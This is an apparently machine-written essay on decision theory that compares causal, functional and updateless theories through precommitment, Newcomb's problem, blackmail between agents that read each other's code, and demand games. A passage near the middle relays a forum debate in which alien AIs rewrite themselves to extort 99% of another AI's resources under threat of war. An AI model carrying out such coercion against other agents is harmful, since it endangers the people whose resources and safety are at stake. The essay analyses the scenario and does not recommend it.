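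She doesn't need to be very good at predicting him. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting in any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) instead of $3.

In the second scenario, the buyer knows on Monday that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But a causal buyer can foresee that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. The two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations, but this is a sure loss under either calculation.

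Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't bind himself on Monday. If he could, he would have four plans to choose from: paying to cancel, buying box 1, buying box 2, and refusing everything. Refusing everything is better than paying to cancel in every case, so the sure loss of $0.20 disappears. But a causal buyer wouldn't commit to refusing everything. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so his commitment can't change it, and he still expects to gain at least $0.50 from one of the boxes. He would therefore commit to buying that box, replacing a certain loss of $0.20 with an average loss of $0.25. To avoid both losses, he would have to commit before Sunday, while his commitment could still influence what she put in the boxes.

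Defenders of CDT could say that the buyer should toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a causal agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and that a seller who sees the buyer take one out could leave both boxes empty. They are more hopeful about a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities for the boxes' contents and judges each option by the worst set he takes seriously. He would refuse to buy, and would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

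They accept that some changes of mind are harmless. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent wants to commit to one box before the predictor examines it and wants both boxes afterwards, because after the examination the agent can no longer influence the contents. No such loss of influence occurs between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's choice as a fact to predict, and on Tuesday the buyer treats it as an option.

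Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, defends treating one's own later choices in this way. He discusses a problem from Ahmed in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, but before finding out what is in the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are the totals:

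| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet "right" when the time comes, so the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers takes one box and expects about $125. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175 with the same prediction. Schwarz doesn't think the agent is making a mistake, because it controls only its present choice, and its later choice is like someone else's. Similarly, two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma could have done better between them, but neither is irrational.

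Suppose a causal agent could make both choices at once, after the prediction. Schwarz calculates that it could never settle on a plan, because whichever one it leaned towards, another would look better. Its only stable state is indecision between two plans, which is worth $75, or $50 less than it would get without the power to bind itself.

### Committed since when?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They write that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act, without spending effort or resources on precommitting. To apply this, one has to know when the imaginary commitment was made and what the agent knew at the time.

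Oesterheld and Conitzer show how awkward it can be to choose the moment of commitment. In one version of CDT, agents carry out the plan they would have committed to just before the first decision in a problem. Suppose such an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box, because on Thursday it would have committed to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come on Saturday, after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

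UDT avoids this by using the agent's prior beliefs instead of a date. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's model of blackmail, asks whether it would matter in counterfactual mugging if the coin had landed a thousand years ago. It would not, since the agent has only just learned of it. The post on commitment theory goes further and considers a coin whose result was determined from the beginning. Someone who pays even then is acting on a commitment made without knowing the result, although no other result was ever possible.

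FDT's formula has one place for beliefs, P, and another for observations, x. If the news that the coin landed heads goes in as x, the agent considers what its function should return on that input, and pays. If the agent has already absorbed the news into P, it gives tails no weight and keeps the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that P should be the prior. But the prior has to come from somewhere, and designers who already knew how the coin had landed could build that in. The claim that FDT agents act as they would have precommitted to act therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior.

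FDT sometimes also recommends an act that the agent never had reason to commit to. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who values being alive. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. No commitment he could have made would have affected his father's decision. An agent that acted only on commitments it had reason to make would stay childless and, by its own standards, be happier.

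### Whether a fixed program can commit first

A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* asked why the victim, a countess, couldn't have precommitted to ignore blackmail. Someone replied, much as Schelling might have, that whoever precommits first wins, so she would have had to commit before the threat, and the blackmailer would have had to know about it.

Another commenter argued that "first" has no meaning here, because an agent's source code already gives it what the LessWrong wiki calls effective pre-commitment. On this view, people who say they are making a precommitment are just revealing a fact about their strategy, which they may have only just discovered themselves. An agent can therefore pay in counterfactual mugging without having decided to beforehand, as long as its program makes it pay.

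The other side objected that people do change. Someone may lose their nerve over a drastic plan because they haven't yet committed to it, then make up their mind and be able to carry it out five minutes later. The two sides partly resolved this by distinguishing the program an agent runs at ten o'clock from the one it runs at eleven. A decision at half past ten can help determine what is true of the agent at eleven, even though no decision can change it.

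They also came to agree that the date matters for a narrow commitment, such as a vow to ignore one particular blackmailer, but not for a strategy that already covers every commitment the agent might learn about. An agent whose strategy has gaps can still gain by committing early, because the other party may give in when faced with a commitment its own strategy doesn't cover. Most people are in this position, and so is a causal agent, which is programmed to give in when it learns that a threat is binding. When both agents have complete programs, the date doesn't matter, but each program still has to include a response to what the other contains.

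### Resolve, intention and binding in philosophy

In an older philosophical debate about similar questions, Edward McClennen called an agent resolute if it adopts a plan and carries it through, even at points where it would otherwise choose differently. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow. The causal buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday is sophisticated, while a resolute buyer would keep the money. But resolute agents violate separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead and not on how the agent got there. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this violation is the problem in the peppermint example.

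David Gauthier also argued for judging plans instead of single acts, and Soares and Fallenstein list him among the forerunners of UDT. By 1994 he had added the condition that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent is still doing better than it would have done without adopting the plan. The hitchhiker in the city meets this condition, since without the promise it would be dead. Someone whose threat has failed does not, because carrying out the threat would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier's agent therefore keeps its promises but doesn't carry out failed threats, so anyone who can predict it has no reason to fear its threats.

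Gregory Kavka questioned whether an agent can form the necessary intention. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the recipient can keep it without drinking. The rules forbid outside devices such as a side bet. Kavka thought that someone who knows they will have no reason to drink can't intend to. He had found the same difficulty in nuclear deterrence, where a government may have good reason to intend retaliation but no reason to retaliate once deterrence has failed. An updateless agent drinks the toxin, provided the billionaire can tell that it will.

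Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. In their example, Eve is offered an apple cut into infinitely many slices. Each slice is worth eating, whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden. No single slice makes the difference, so she eats them all. If she could bind herself, she would commit to eating only finitely many. Christopher Meacham (2010) showed that this defence would also excuse theories in many other disputed cases, and rejected it. He suggested that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, a proposal that Soares and Fallenstein consider close to Dai's theory.

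The defence would excuse a causal agent left in the desert. It helps less with Retro Blackmail, where the agent can bind itself and chooses not to, and it doesn't excuse a causal buyer who binds himself on Monday to buy a box.

Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argued that causal reasoning recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In his causal diagrams, the agent's state of decision precedes and influences both the act and the prediction, so an agent that settles its decision is also choosing a cause of the prediction. Spohn's agent needs no contract to take one box, but only if its present deliberation is what the predictor detected.

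### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Schwarz's distinction between a useful pattern of behaviour and a rational act also applies to blackmail. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone with a secret that would ruin them, who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely well, but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

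In this example, whether an FDT agent pays depends on how accurate the blackmailer's predictions are. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and he blackmails only people he expects to pay. If he is wrong 1% of the time, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose less than a dollar, so an FDT agent pays. It refuses only if he is wrong less than about one time in a million. At that accuracy, an FDT agent will almost never receive a letter, though refusing still looks terrible to someone holding one.

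Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the argument from precommitment, which they say gets its force from the utility that FDT agents achieve. They also say that a correct theory should recommend its own use. CDT tells its followers to stop using it in future dilemmas if they can. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that CDT does this and see nothing wrong with choosing differently at different times. It might be perfectly rational to take a pill that makes someone immune to blackmail by making them irrational.

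Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets a letter, as an engineer would when deciding which kind to build. Schwarz thinks counting this is reasonable, but then the answer depends on the environment. An engineer whose agent was going to live among people who punish FDT agents would be wise to build another kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such an environment unfair, so their claim that FDT endorses its own use depends on a definition of fairness that they haven't been able to complete.

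In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about other people and has a vengeful streak. If the agent would rather be ruined than submit, refusing to pay is its best act, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. The insured driver in Chicken uses the same method, changing her payoffs and then doing what is best for her. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

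If a blackmailer sends the same letter to everyone, without trying to predict who will pay, an FDT agent pays the dollar he demands, because refusing would not have prevented the letter. An agent that refuses out of pride is ruined, because it doesn't distinguish this blackmailer from one who threatens only those he expects to pay.

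## Blackmail between agents that read each other's programs

A blackmailer who can read his victim's program doesn't have to guess whether she will pay. *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, examines what happens when she can read his program too. It is Armstrong's account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop on decision theory.

The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. The Baron threatens to reveal it unless she gives him money, although exposure would be just as bad for him. These are the payoffs, with the Baron's first:

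| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Exposure costs each of them 100, and a payment moves 10 from her to him. Once she has paid or refused, revealing the affair can only hurt the Baron, so he needs a commitment to make his threat credible. Armstrong gives him four to choose from, which he calls tactics. Each one fixes the Baron's response to either choice she might make:

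| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

If the Baron blackmails her, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. If he chooses any of his other options, paying only makes her worse off. Blackmail is his best option.

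The Baron seems to face a regress, because his choice depends on what she will do, which depends on what she expects him to do, and so on. He avoids it by assuming, whenever he considers a tactic, that she already believes he is using it.

Since she pays, he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also threaten to burn his palace and boil himself in tar. He would lose nothing by adding this, as long as he could still commit to it.

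### The two programs

Armstrong adds a formal version in which each player's program has access to the other's source code. The Baron's program takes the Countess's code as its input and works like this:

1. Value a payment at 10 and exposure at −100.
2. Check from the Countess's code whether she would treat the Baron's behaviour as a fixed fact, and continue if she would.
3. List the four tactics.
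4. For each tactic, run the Countess's program with that tactic as an input, and calculate the Baron's payoff from her reply.
5. Choose the tactic with the highest payoff.

The Countess's program takes the Baron's code and a fact about the world, X:

1. If X settles which tactic the Baron is using, treat that tactic as fixed.
2. If it doesn't, run the Baron's program on the Countess's code until it produces a tactic, and treat that tactic as fixed.
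3. Value paying at −10 and exposure at −100.
4. List the two options, paying and not paying.
5. Calculate the payoff of each option given the Baron's tactic, and choose the better one.

Suppose the Countess initially knows nothing about the Baron's tactic. Her program runs his at line 2. His program then tries each tactic on a copy of hers, supplying the tactic as X. The copy therefore has its answer at line 1 and never runs the Baron's program, so the two don't simulate each other forever. The copy refuses to pay in the first three runs and pays in the fourth, so the tactics are worth 0, −100, 0 and 10 to the Baron, and his program returns "blackmail". The Countess then compares −10 with −100 and pays.

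Each player has predicted the other correctly. Armstrong adds in the comments that after the Baron decides, he can check his prediction by running her program, because it stops simulating him as soon as it finds his tactic.

The Baron's program has no instructions for dealing with a Countess who fails the check at line 2. Armstrong calls both programs incomplete and warns that they may do badly against other opponents or get stuck in a loop.

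### Superior epistemic vantage

The Baron has to act after the Countess, so that he can respond to her choice and she can't respond to his. He also has to be able to commit to a tactic, and she has to believe he has done so.

*The Blackmail Equation* restates these conditions for two programs. The players exchange source code, and both are rational. The Countess can only pay or not pay, while the Baron can make his action depend on hers. She treats his decision as a fact she can't influence, and he knows that she does. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. An agent has it over another if it chooses its reply knowing that the other treats that reply as fixed.

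One commenter complained that this assumes away almost everything difficult, because it is extremely hard to convince anyone that you will do something you would clearly rather not do. That is a good objection to applying the model to human blackmailers. Programs that exchange source code might avoid the difficulty, but only if the Countess can tell that the code she read is the code the Baron is running.

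Two agents can't each have a superior epistemic vantage over the other. If the Baron has one over the Countess, she treats his tactic as fixed while she decides. If she also has one over him, she chooses among her own conditional replies by considering how he would respond to each. But then she is treating his tactic as dependent on her choice, so he is wrong to think that she treats it as fixed. Armstrong originally argued that the two programs would fall into an infinite loop, but withdrew that claim because it is true only of certain naive algorithms. The revised argument requires only that both players be right about each other.

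Armstrong calls even the revised argument "a lie", because the exact version would be tedious to write out. For example, the Countess can speculate about the Baron acting differently, as long as they both know this will never affect her decision.

The argument allows chains, in which the Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, has a superior epistemic vantage over the Baron while the Baron has one over the Countess. The Archduke could commit to shooting the Baron for choosing blackmail or blabbermouth, which leaves the Baron with his two other tactics, each worth 0. A commenter replied that the Archduke doesn't need this vantage. He only has to make exposing the affair unacceptable to the Baron and let the Countess know, so that she can safely refuse to pay. If she doesn't know, the Baron can still blackmail her, and the Archduke will never have an occasion to shoot.

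The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in the Baron's position. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence that has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far. Omega adopts a rule that makes the contents of box B depend on the choice it predicts. The chooser cannot make their choice depend on which rule Omega adopts. Like the Countess, they have to accept the rule and pick an act.

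Being in the lower position is bad for the Countess because the Baron profits at her expense. It isn't always bad, since someone who takes only box B usually leaves with a million dollars.

### A Countess who refuses

The first version of the post concluded that the Countess could never escape her position. Yudkowsky corrected this in the comments, writing that only a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. The Baron wins if he happens to have a superior vantage, but nothing in the model guarantees that he can always get one. The Countess can decide not to pay whatever the Baron does, and she need not care if his program then goes into an infinite loop or fails to reach the answer he wants.

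Armstrong replied that a Countess who treats the Baron's actions as fixed can't later stop doing so, because if she could, she wouldn't really be treating them as fixed. This may be true of a Countess who already has that program, but it gives her designer no reason to choose it.

The designer could instead give her a program that returns "don't pay" on every input. The Baron's tactics would then be worth 0, −100, 0 and −100 to him, so he would do best to keep quiet. The Countess would get 0, compared with −10 for the original Countess, even though her program never looks at the Baron's code.

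For this reason, another commenter thought that "epistemic" was the wrong word. On this view, the Baron's advantage is instrumental, and the Countess can be blackmailed only because her decision algorithm is defective. Armstrong's programs support the objection, because the original Countess predicts the Baron perfectly. Her payoffs don't explain her weakness either, since both lose 100 from exposure. A further comment pointed out that after paying, she could blackmail the Baron and recover her money with a bonus, and he could then do the same to her. She is the victim because her program fixes the Baron's tactic before taking into account how that tactic depends on her.

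Armstrong answered that nobody yet knew how to design an algorithm that reliably responds to offers but not to threats, so "defective" would have to describe every algorithm anyone could build. This is a reasonable defence of the Countess as an example of a general-purpose agent, but in this game a one-line program is enough to protect her.

Parfit had already discussed people who ignore threats in *Reasons and Persons*. According to a commenter's summary, he favours ignoring threats and keeping promises when everyone's dispositions are transparent.

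In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also objects that FDT evaluates the act of refusing partly by what happens in situations where there is no threat to refuse. This objection doesn't apply to someone designing a Countess before the Baron reads her program, because the design causes him not to blackmail her.

### How often she has to refuse

The Countess doesn't have to be certain to refuse. Suppose she refuses with probability r, whatever the Baron does, and otherwise pays when threatened. The threat is then worth

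10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r

to the Baron. Keeping quiet is worth 0, so the threat pays only if r is below 1/11, or about 9%. If she refuses one time in twenty, he can expect to gain 4.5 by threatening her. If she refuses one time in five, he can expect to lose 12.

If he does threaten her, her expected payoff is −10(1 − r) − 100r = −10 − 90r, so any chance of refusing that is too small to deter him leaves her worse off than always paying. If she refuses slightly less than 1/11 of the time, she loses about 18 on average, nearly twice what she would lose by always paying. If she refuses slightly more than 1/11 of the time, and the Baron knows it, he leaves her alone and she loses nothing.

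If the blackmailer demands d and loses c when the threat fails, the threat is profitable on average when r is below the threshold d/(d + c). Suppose he asks for 90 instead of 10. Paying is still better for the Countess than exposure, and the threshold rises to 90/190, or about 47%. (This assumes that she is no more likely to refuse a larger demand, which seems doubtful.) The boiling tar also adds to his expected losses. If it raises c to 1,000, a demand of 10 is profitable only if the Countess refuses less than about 1% of the time.

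The probability r can also describe a Baron who doesn't know which kind of Countess he is dealing with. If one Countess in five always refuses and he can't tell which, he loses on average by threatening any of them, so the ones who refuse also protect the others. If he can read their programs, he threatens only the ones who will pay.

Suppose half of the Countesses always pay and half never do, and the blackmailer identifies each kind with 99% accuracy by reading their programs. He threatens only those he takes to be payers. He then expects to gain 10 − 110 × 0.01 = 8.9 from each threat. A Countess who always refuses is threatened 1% of the time and expects to lose 1, while one who always pays is threatened 99% of the time and expects to lose 9.9.

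Some blackmailers don't respond to any of this. Commenters discussing Armstrong's post worried about being blackmailed by "a jumble of wires", meaning an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs. Forum users elsewhere imagined a stupid man with a gun who would give in to threats himself, assumes everyone else would too, and shoots those who don't.

Suppose a fraction w of Barons threaten everyone, and the rest threaten only those they know will pay. A Countess who always pays loses 10 whichever Baron she meets. One who never pays loses 100w on average, so refusing is better if w is less than 1/10. A Countess might do better still by paying only the Barons who threaten everyone, if she can identify them and no other Baron can profit by becoming one.

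No program can contain a tailored reply to every possible opponent. A commenter explained that for any set of programs, there are more possible tables of replies to them than programs in the set. A Countess who does well against calculating Barons may therefore have to do badly against some others, and there may be no single program that is the rational one.

### The extortionist who wants 99%

Ravid and Raemon (2020), in *Blackmail / Extortion*, define blackmail as coercion by threatening to reveal information, and extortion as the more general practice of threatening people to get something from them. A well-known example of extortion on the forum comes from a debate about whether it would be safe to build an AI that uses CDT and let it rewrite itself. A UDT supporter worried that alien AIs could modify themselves to demand 99% of the resources of any AI they met that was descended from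 a CDT agent. If it refused, they would start a war, even one that would destroy both sides.

A defender of CDT asked why causal agents were special, since the aliens could make the same threat against an AI descended from an updateless one. If the aliens could prove what their source code was, and that war would be worse than giving up the 99%, he hoped any AI would give it up.

The supporter of UDT replied that the aliens first have to decide whether to modify themselves. If they expect to meet a causal agent, they can be sure that the modification will benefit them. If they expect to meet an updateless agent, it might not, because that agent considers the connection between its decision and their prediction of it. The supporter said only "might" because nobody had fully specified UDT.

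The Baron's formula shows how much the victim's reputation matters here. Suppose the 99% is worth 99 to the aliens. If they would also lose 99 in a war, the threat is worth making as long as the victim refuses less than half the time. They would have to lose 990 for the threshold to be as low as the Baron's 1/11. An agent that refuses often enough to deter the Baron might still be a good target for the aliens. But if they are certain that the victim will give in, they can threaten a war of any size, including one that they wouldn't survive.

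The causal AI can still be blackmailed even if it can rewrite itself. As in Retro Blackmail, it treats anything that happened before the rewrite as beyond its influence, so its successor would still give in to an alien AI that could prove it had committed itself before then.

The threat would work only if the aliens could prove what their code was without giving the victim advance notice, and the defender of CDT doubted that they could. He imagined the victim lending them secure hardware, which would monitor the installation of their new program before they returned it. But this would warn the victim of their plan, and the victim could rewrite itself before handing over the hardware.

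His opponent suggested that a sufficiently powerful victim might discover the code unaided by working out the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, then simulating everything up to the creation of the alien AI. Another participant objected that quantum events appear truly random. A simulation of the whole universe also wouldn't tell the victim which part of it was its own. The supporter of UDT conceded that the argument assumes a universe in which superintelligent AIs naturally have enough evidence to infer each other's code.

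If they do, a causal AI could be extorted without receiving a message, just because it is too good at working out what others have committed to. One participant said this explained his aversion to knowing the details of what other people are thinking. Knowing them can put him at a disadvantage in negotiations, unless he can convincingly pretend not to know.

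## Who moves first when one agent can predict the other

In August 2009, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post on timeless decision theory, Wei Dai proposed a general rule for which agent has to give way. He realised that working backwards from the last move in time can't solve a game between timeless agents, because they may respond to choices nobody has made yet. He suggested instead ordering their decisions by which agent can simulate the other.

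Suppose A can simulate B, but B can't simulate A. For Dai, being able to simulate B means having trustworthy information about his source code and either enough computing power to run it or enough intelligence to analyse it by reliable shortcuts. B can treat A's choice as depending on his, but A can work out what B's program returns, so she has to take his choice as given. B therefore moves first in logical order, whatever the order in time. He also has a superior epistemic position to hers, as the Baron does to the Countess's.

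In Chicken, the weaker predictor, B, wins. B goes straight, as a driver does when he moves first and his opponent can still swerve. A predicts this perfectly and swerves, so B doesn't have to throw away his steering wheel to prove he won't turn.

B can foresee A's reply without simulating her. He only needs to know that she will find out his move and then do what is best for her.

Yudkowsky thought moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage and asked for counterexamples, which others soon supplied. A general who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage if the enemy doesn't know his. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a price first. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can simulate the other wins.

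Someone then imagined a rock-paper-scissors tournament for programs that can read each other's code and have 100 million steps in which to choose. The suggested strategy was to scramble a random starting number repeatedly until time has almost run out, then base the throw on the result. An opponent with the same computing power couldn't compute that result any sooner. Being easy to simulate is an advantage only in games like Chicken, where the best reply to a stubborn move is to give in.

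### The demand game

Vladimir Slepnev, a forum contributor, described a game in which the same thing happens with money. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate him. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but he has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. He therefore writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

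| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise $0 | $0 |

He stops at 9 because a demand for 10 would leave the agent with no reason to write 0.

Slepnev called this "the stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences would presumably agree to take $5 each, so a superintelligence does worse against a human than against its equal. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that predictive power can harm an agent in this way.

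The agent runs a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy that it can prove would lead to that outcome, using the standard axioms of arithmetic. It adopts the first such policy it finds. In the demand game, it starts by looking for a way to get $10. But it can compute that the human writes 9, so any number above 1 would earn it nothing. It finds no proof until it gets down to $1, where it proves that writing 1 would earn it $1.

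In Retro Blackmail, the same search leads the agent to refuse. The researcher predicts the agent by examining its code, so the agent can prove that if it refuses, he won't release the virus. The human in the demand game has only a general idea of how the agent works, so the agent finds no proof that he would have written a lower number if it were less accommodating.

A reader later suggested to Soares that an updateless agent would do better to always write 5, since people would then learn that they couldn't bully it. Soares replied that most people agree about how an ideal agent should reason here, but that it is hard to write an algorithm that reasons that way. The proof-searching agent, by definition, does not reason that way.

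The prediction doesn't need to be perfect. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2015, shrinks the game so that the numbers go up to 3 and must add up to no more than 3. The interesting choice is then between 1 and 2:

| | Predictor writes 1 | Predictor writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Human writes 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A commenter pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma in the post's title, because the best reply to a demand for 2 is to ask for 1. If the predictor foresees a demand for 2 with probability p, and otherwise writes 2 itself, the human expects 2p from demanding 2 and gets 1 for certain by asking for 1, so he should demand 2 if p is above 1/2. In the ten-dollar game, a human who could count on $5 by writing 5 should write 9 if the agent has more than a 5/9 chance (about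 56%) of foreseeing it and giving way.

Commenters disagreed about whether the human had committed himself to anything. One said he had merely made a move. Another replied that working out his best move had the same effect as a binding commitment, because the agent no longer had any reason to think he might write something else. A third observed that a player could get the same result by showing his number and leaving the room. I think the comparison with leaving the room is the most helpful.

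 It suggests that when an opponent can predict every choice, every choice works like a visible commitment, and costs nothing to make.

The players in the demand game don't have to communicate. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) calls an interaction acausal if agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action, and says such interactions can matter a great deal.

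### Losing by simulating the predictor

In Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and find out whether box B contains the million. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then gets it $1,000 more. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can work out that the agent will simulate it and then take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000, whereas a less powerful agent that took one box would have got the million.

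*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version using two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual foundation for set theory, is stronger, and can prove that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, but in different systems:

| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Result |
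|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to a fixed length | PA, any length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, any length | ZFC, up to a fixed length | Two boxes, $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills box B if she finds a PA proof that the agent takes one box, so the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box. PA can trace the agent's finite search step by step, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

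When they swap formal systems, the agent can trace the predictor's finite search instead. If she has filled box B, it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If she has left it empty, it can prove that taking both pays $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so she leaves box B empty.

Computing power doesn't fully explain this result, because the losing agent also has weaker axioms. A commenter noted that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The result is still worrying for an agent facing an accurate predictor.

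A participant in an earlier discussion saw no paradox. They said that the problem stipulates a predictor who behaves like a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and that the human in the demand game is likewise a rock that demands $9. No agent can do well against an opponent whose choice to treat it badly is already fixed. Someone replied thirteen years later that the predictor and the human are not like rocks, because both decide by reasoning about the agent. They expect it to work out their choice and then respond to it, and they would have less reason to treat it badly if it were going to do something else.

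Dai had found a similar problem in his own theory. Suppose two similar but not identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. Before it runs the simulation, it can treat the two choices as correlated. Afterwards it knows the first agent's move, so the correlation is gone and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, the extra computing power leaves each of them 1 worse off.

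The trouble comes from the mathematical subroutine that Dai's agent relies on. If the subroutine calculates the other player's move, the agent has in effect updated on that move. Dai's theory includes a rule for choosing the best policy but none for how much the subroutine should calculate.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to doubt that the weaker agent must win. If both players want to move first in logical order, he said, that is a strong reason to think that neither will, and that the solution won't involve any fixed order of decisions. He also held that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. An agent can always leave computing power unused, or follow the strategy it would have followed with less knowledge. If it regrets having more of any of these, its decision procedure is probably inconsistent.

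His point about the order of decisions is plausible for two superintelligences playing the demand game. Neither has a better claim to go first, and if both demand $9, both get nothing. But this doesn't explain how they would settle on $5 each, and they might race to commit instead.

The example also shows a weakness in Dai's rule. Suppose the human can't simulate the agent but knows its policy. If the agent always gives its best reply, he should write 9. If it always writes 5, he should write 5, and if it always writes 9, he should write 1. His computing power is the same in all three cases, but in the last two he has to take the agent's choice as given. Yudkowsky called computing power a red herring for a similar reason. He thought the contest was over which choices depend on which, not over who runs out of computing power first.

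But the human in Soares and Fallenstein's example knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor. The agent may want to go first just as much as he does, but it can't do so by adopting a policy he will never hear about.

Whether computing power harms the agent depends on whether the human's choice is held fixed. Once the human has written 9, an agent that can predict him gets $1, while one that can't might write 5 and get nothing. The harm comes from the human's belief that the agent will predict him and give way. If he didn't know about the agent's abilities, he might not dare to write 9.

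Schelling had shown that having options can be a disadvantage when the other side knows about them, and a commenter on the 2015 post thought it no stranger that a known ability to predict could be one too. Like Schelling's bargainer who is out of reach of messages, the agent gains nothing by ignoring its prediction if the human has already written 9, expecting the agent to act on that prediction.

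Dai made a related objection to the idea that an agent can choose to use less computing power. A timeless agent's decision to do so might be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same, and an opponent that can't simulate the agent can't check that it has stopped thinking. Yudkowsky's principle therefore describes something a good decision procedure should achieve, but the demand game shows that the option to think less isn't enough to achieve it.

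### Deciding before thinking

Another forum contributor, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the agent in Drescher's problem should decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, and not simulate the predictor. A weak predictor could then follow the agent's reasoning far enough to see that it will take one box. Slepnev agreed that this was the right behaviour but said that existing versions of UDT couldn't produce it, because they had no concept of "stop thinking".

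A logically updateless agent doesn't let certain things it could calculate change its policy. Jessica Taylor, commenting on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018), explains that such an agent commits to a policy early in logical time when doing so increases its expected utility. Even a predictor with little computing power can then know what the agent will do. Chris_Leong adds that real predictors are unlikely to be equally accurate about every algorithm, so being easy to predict may be valuable.

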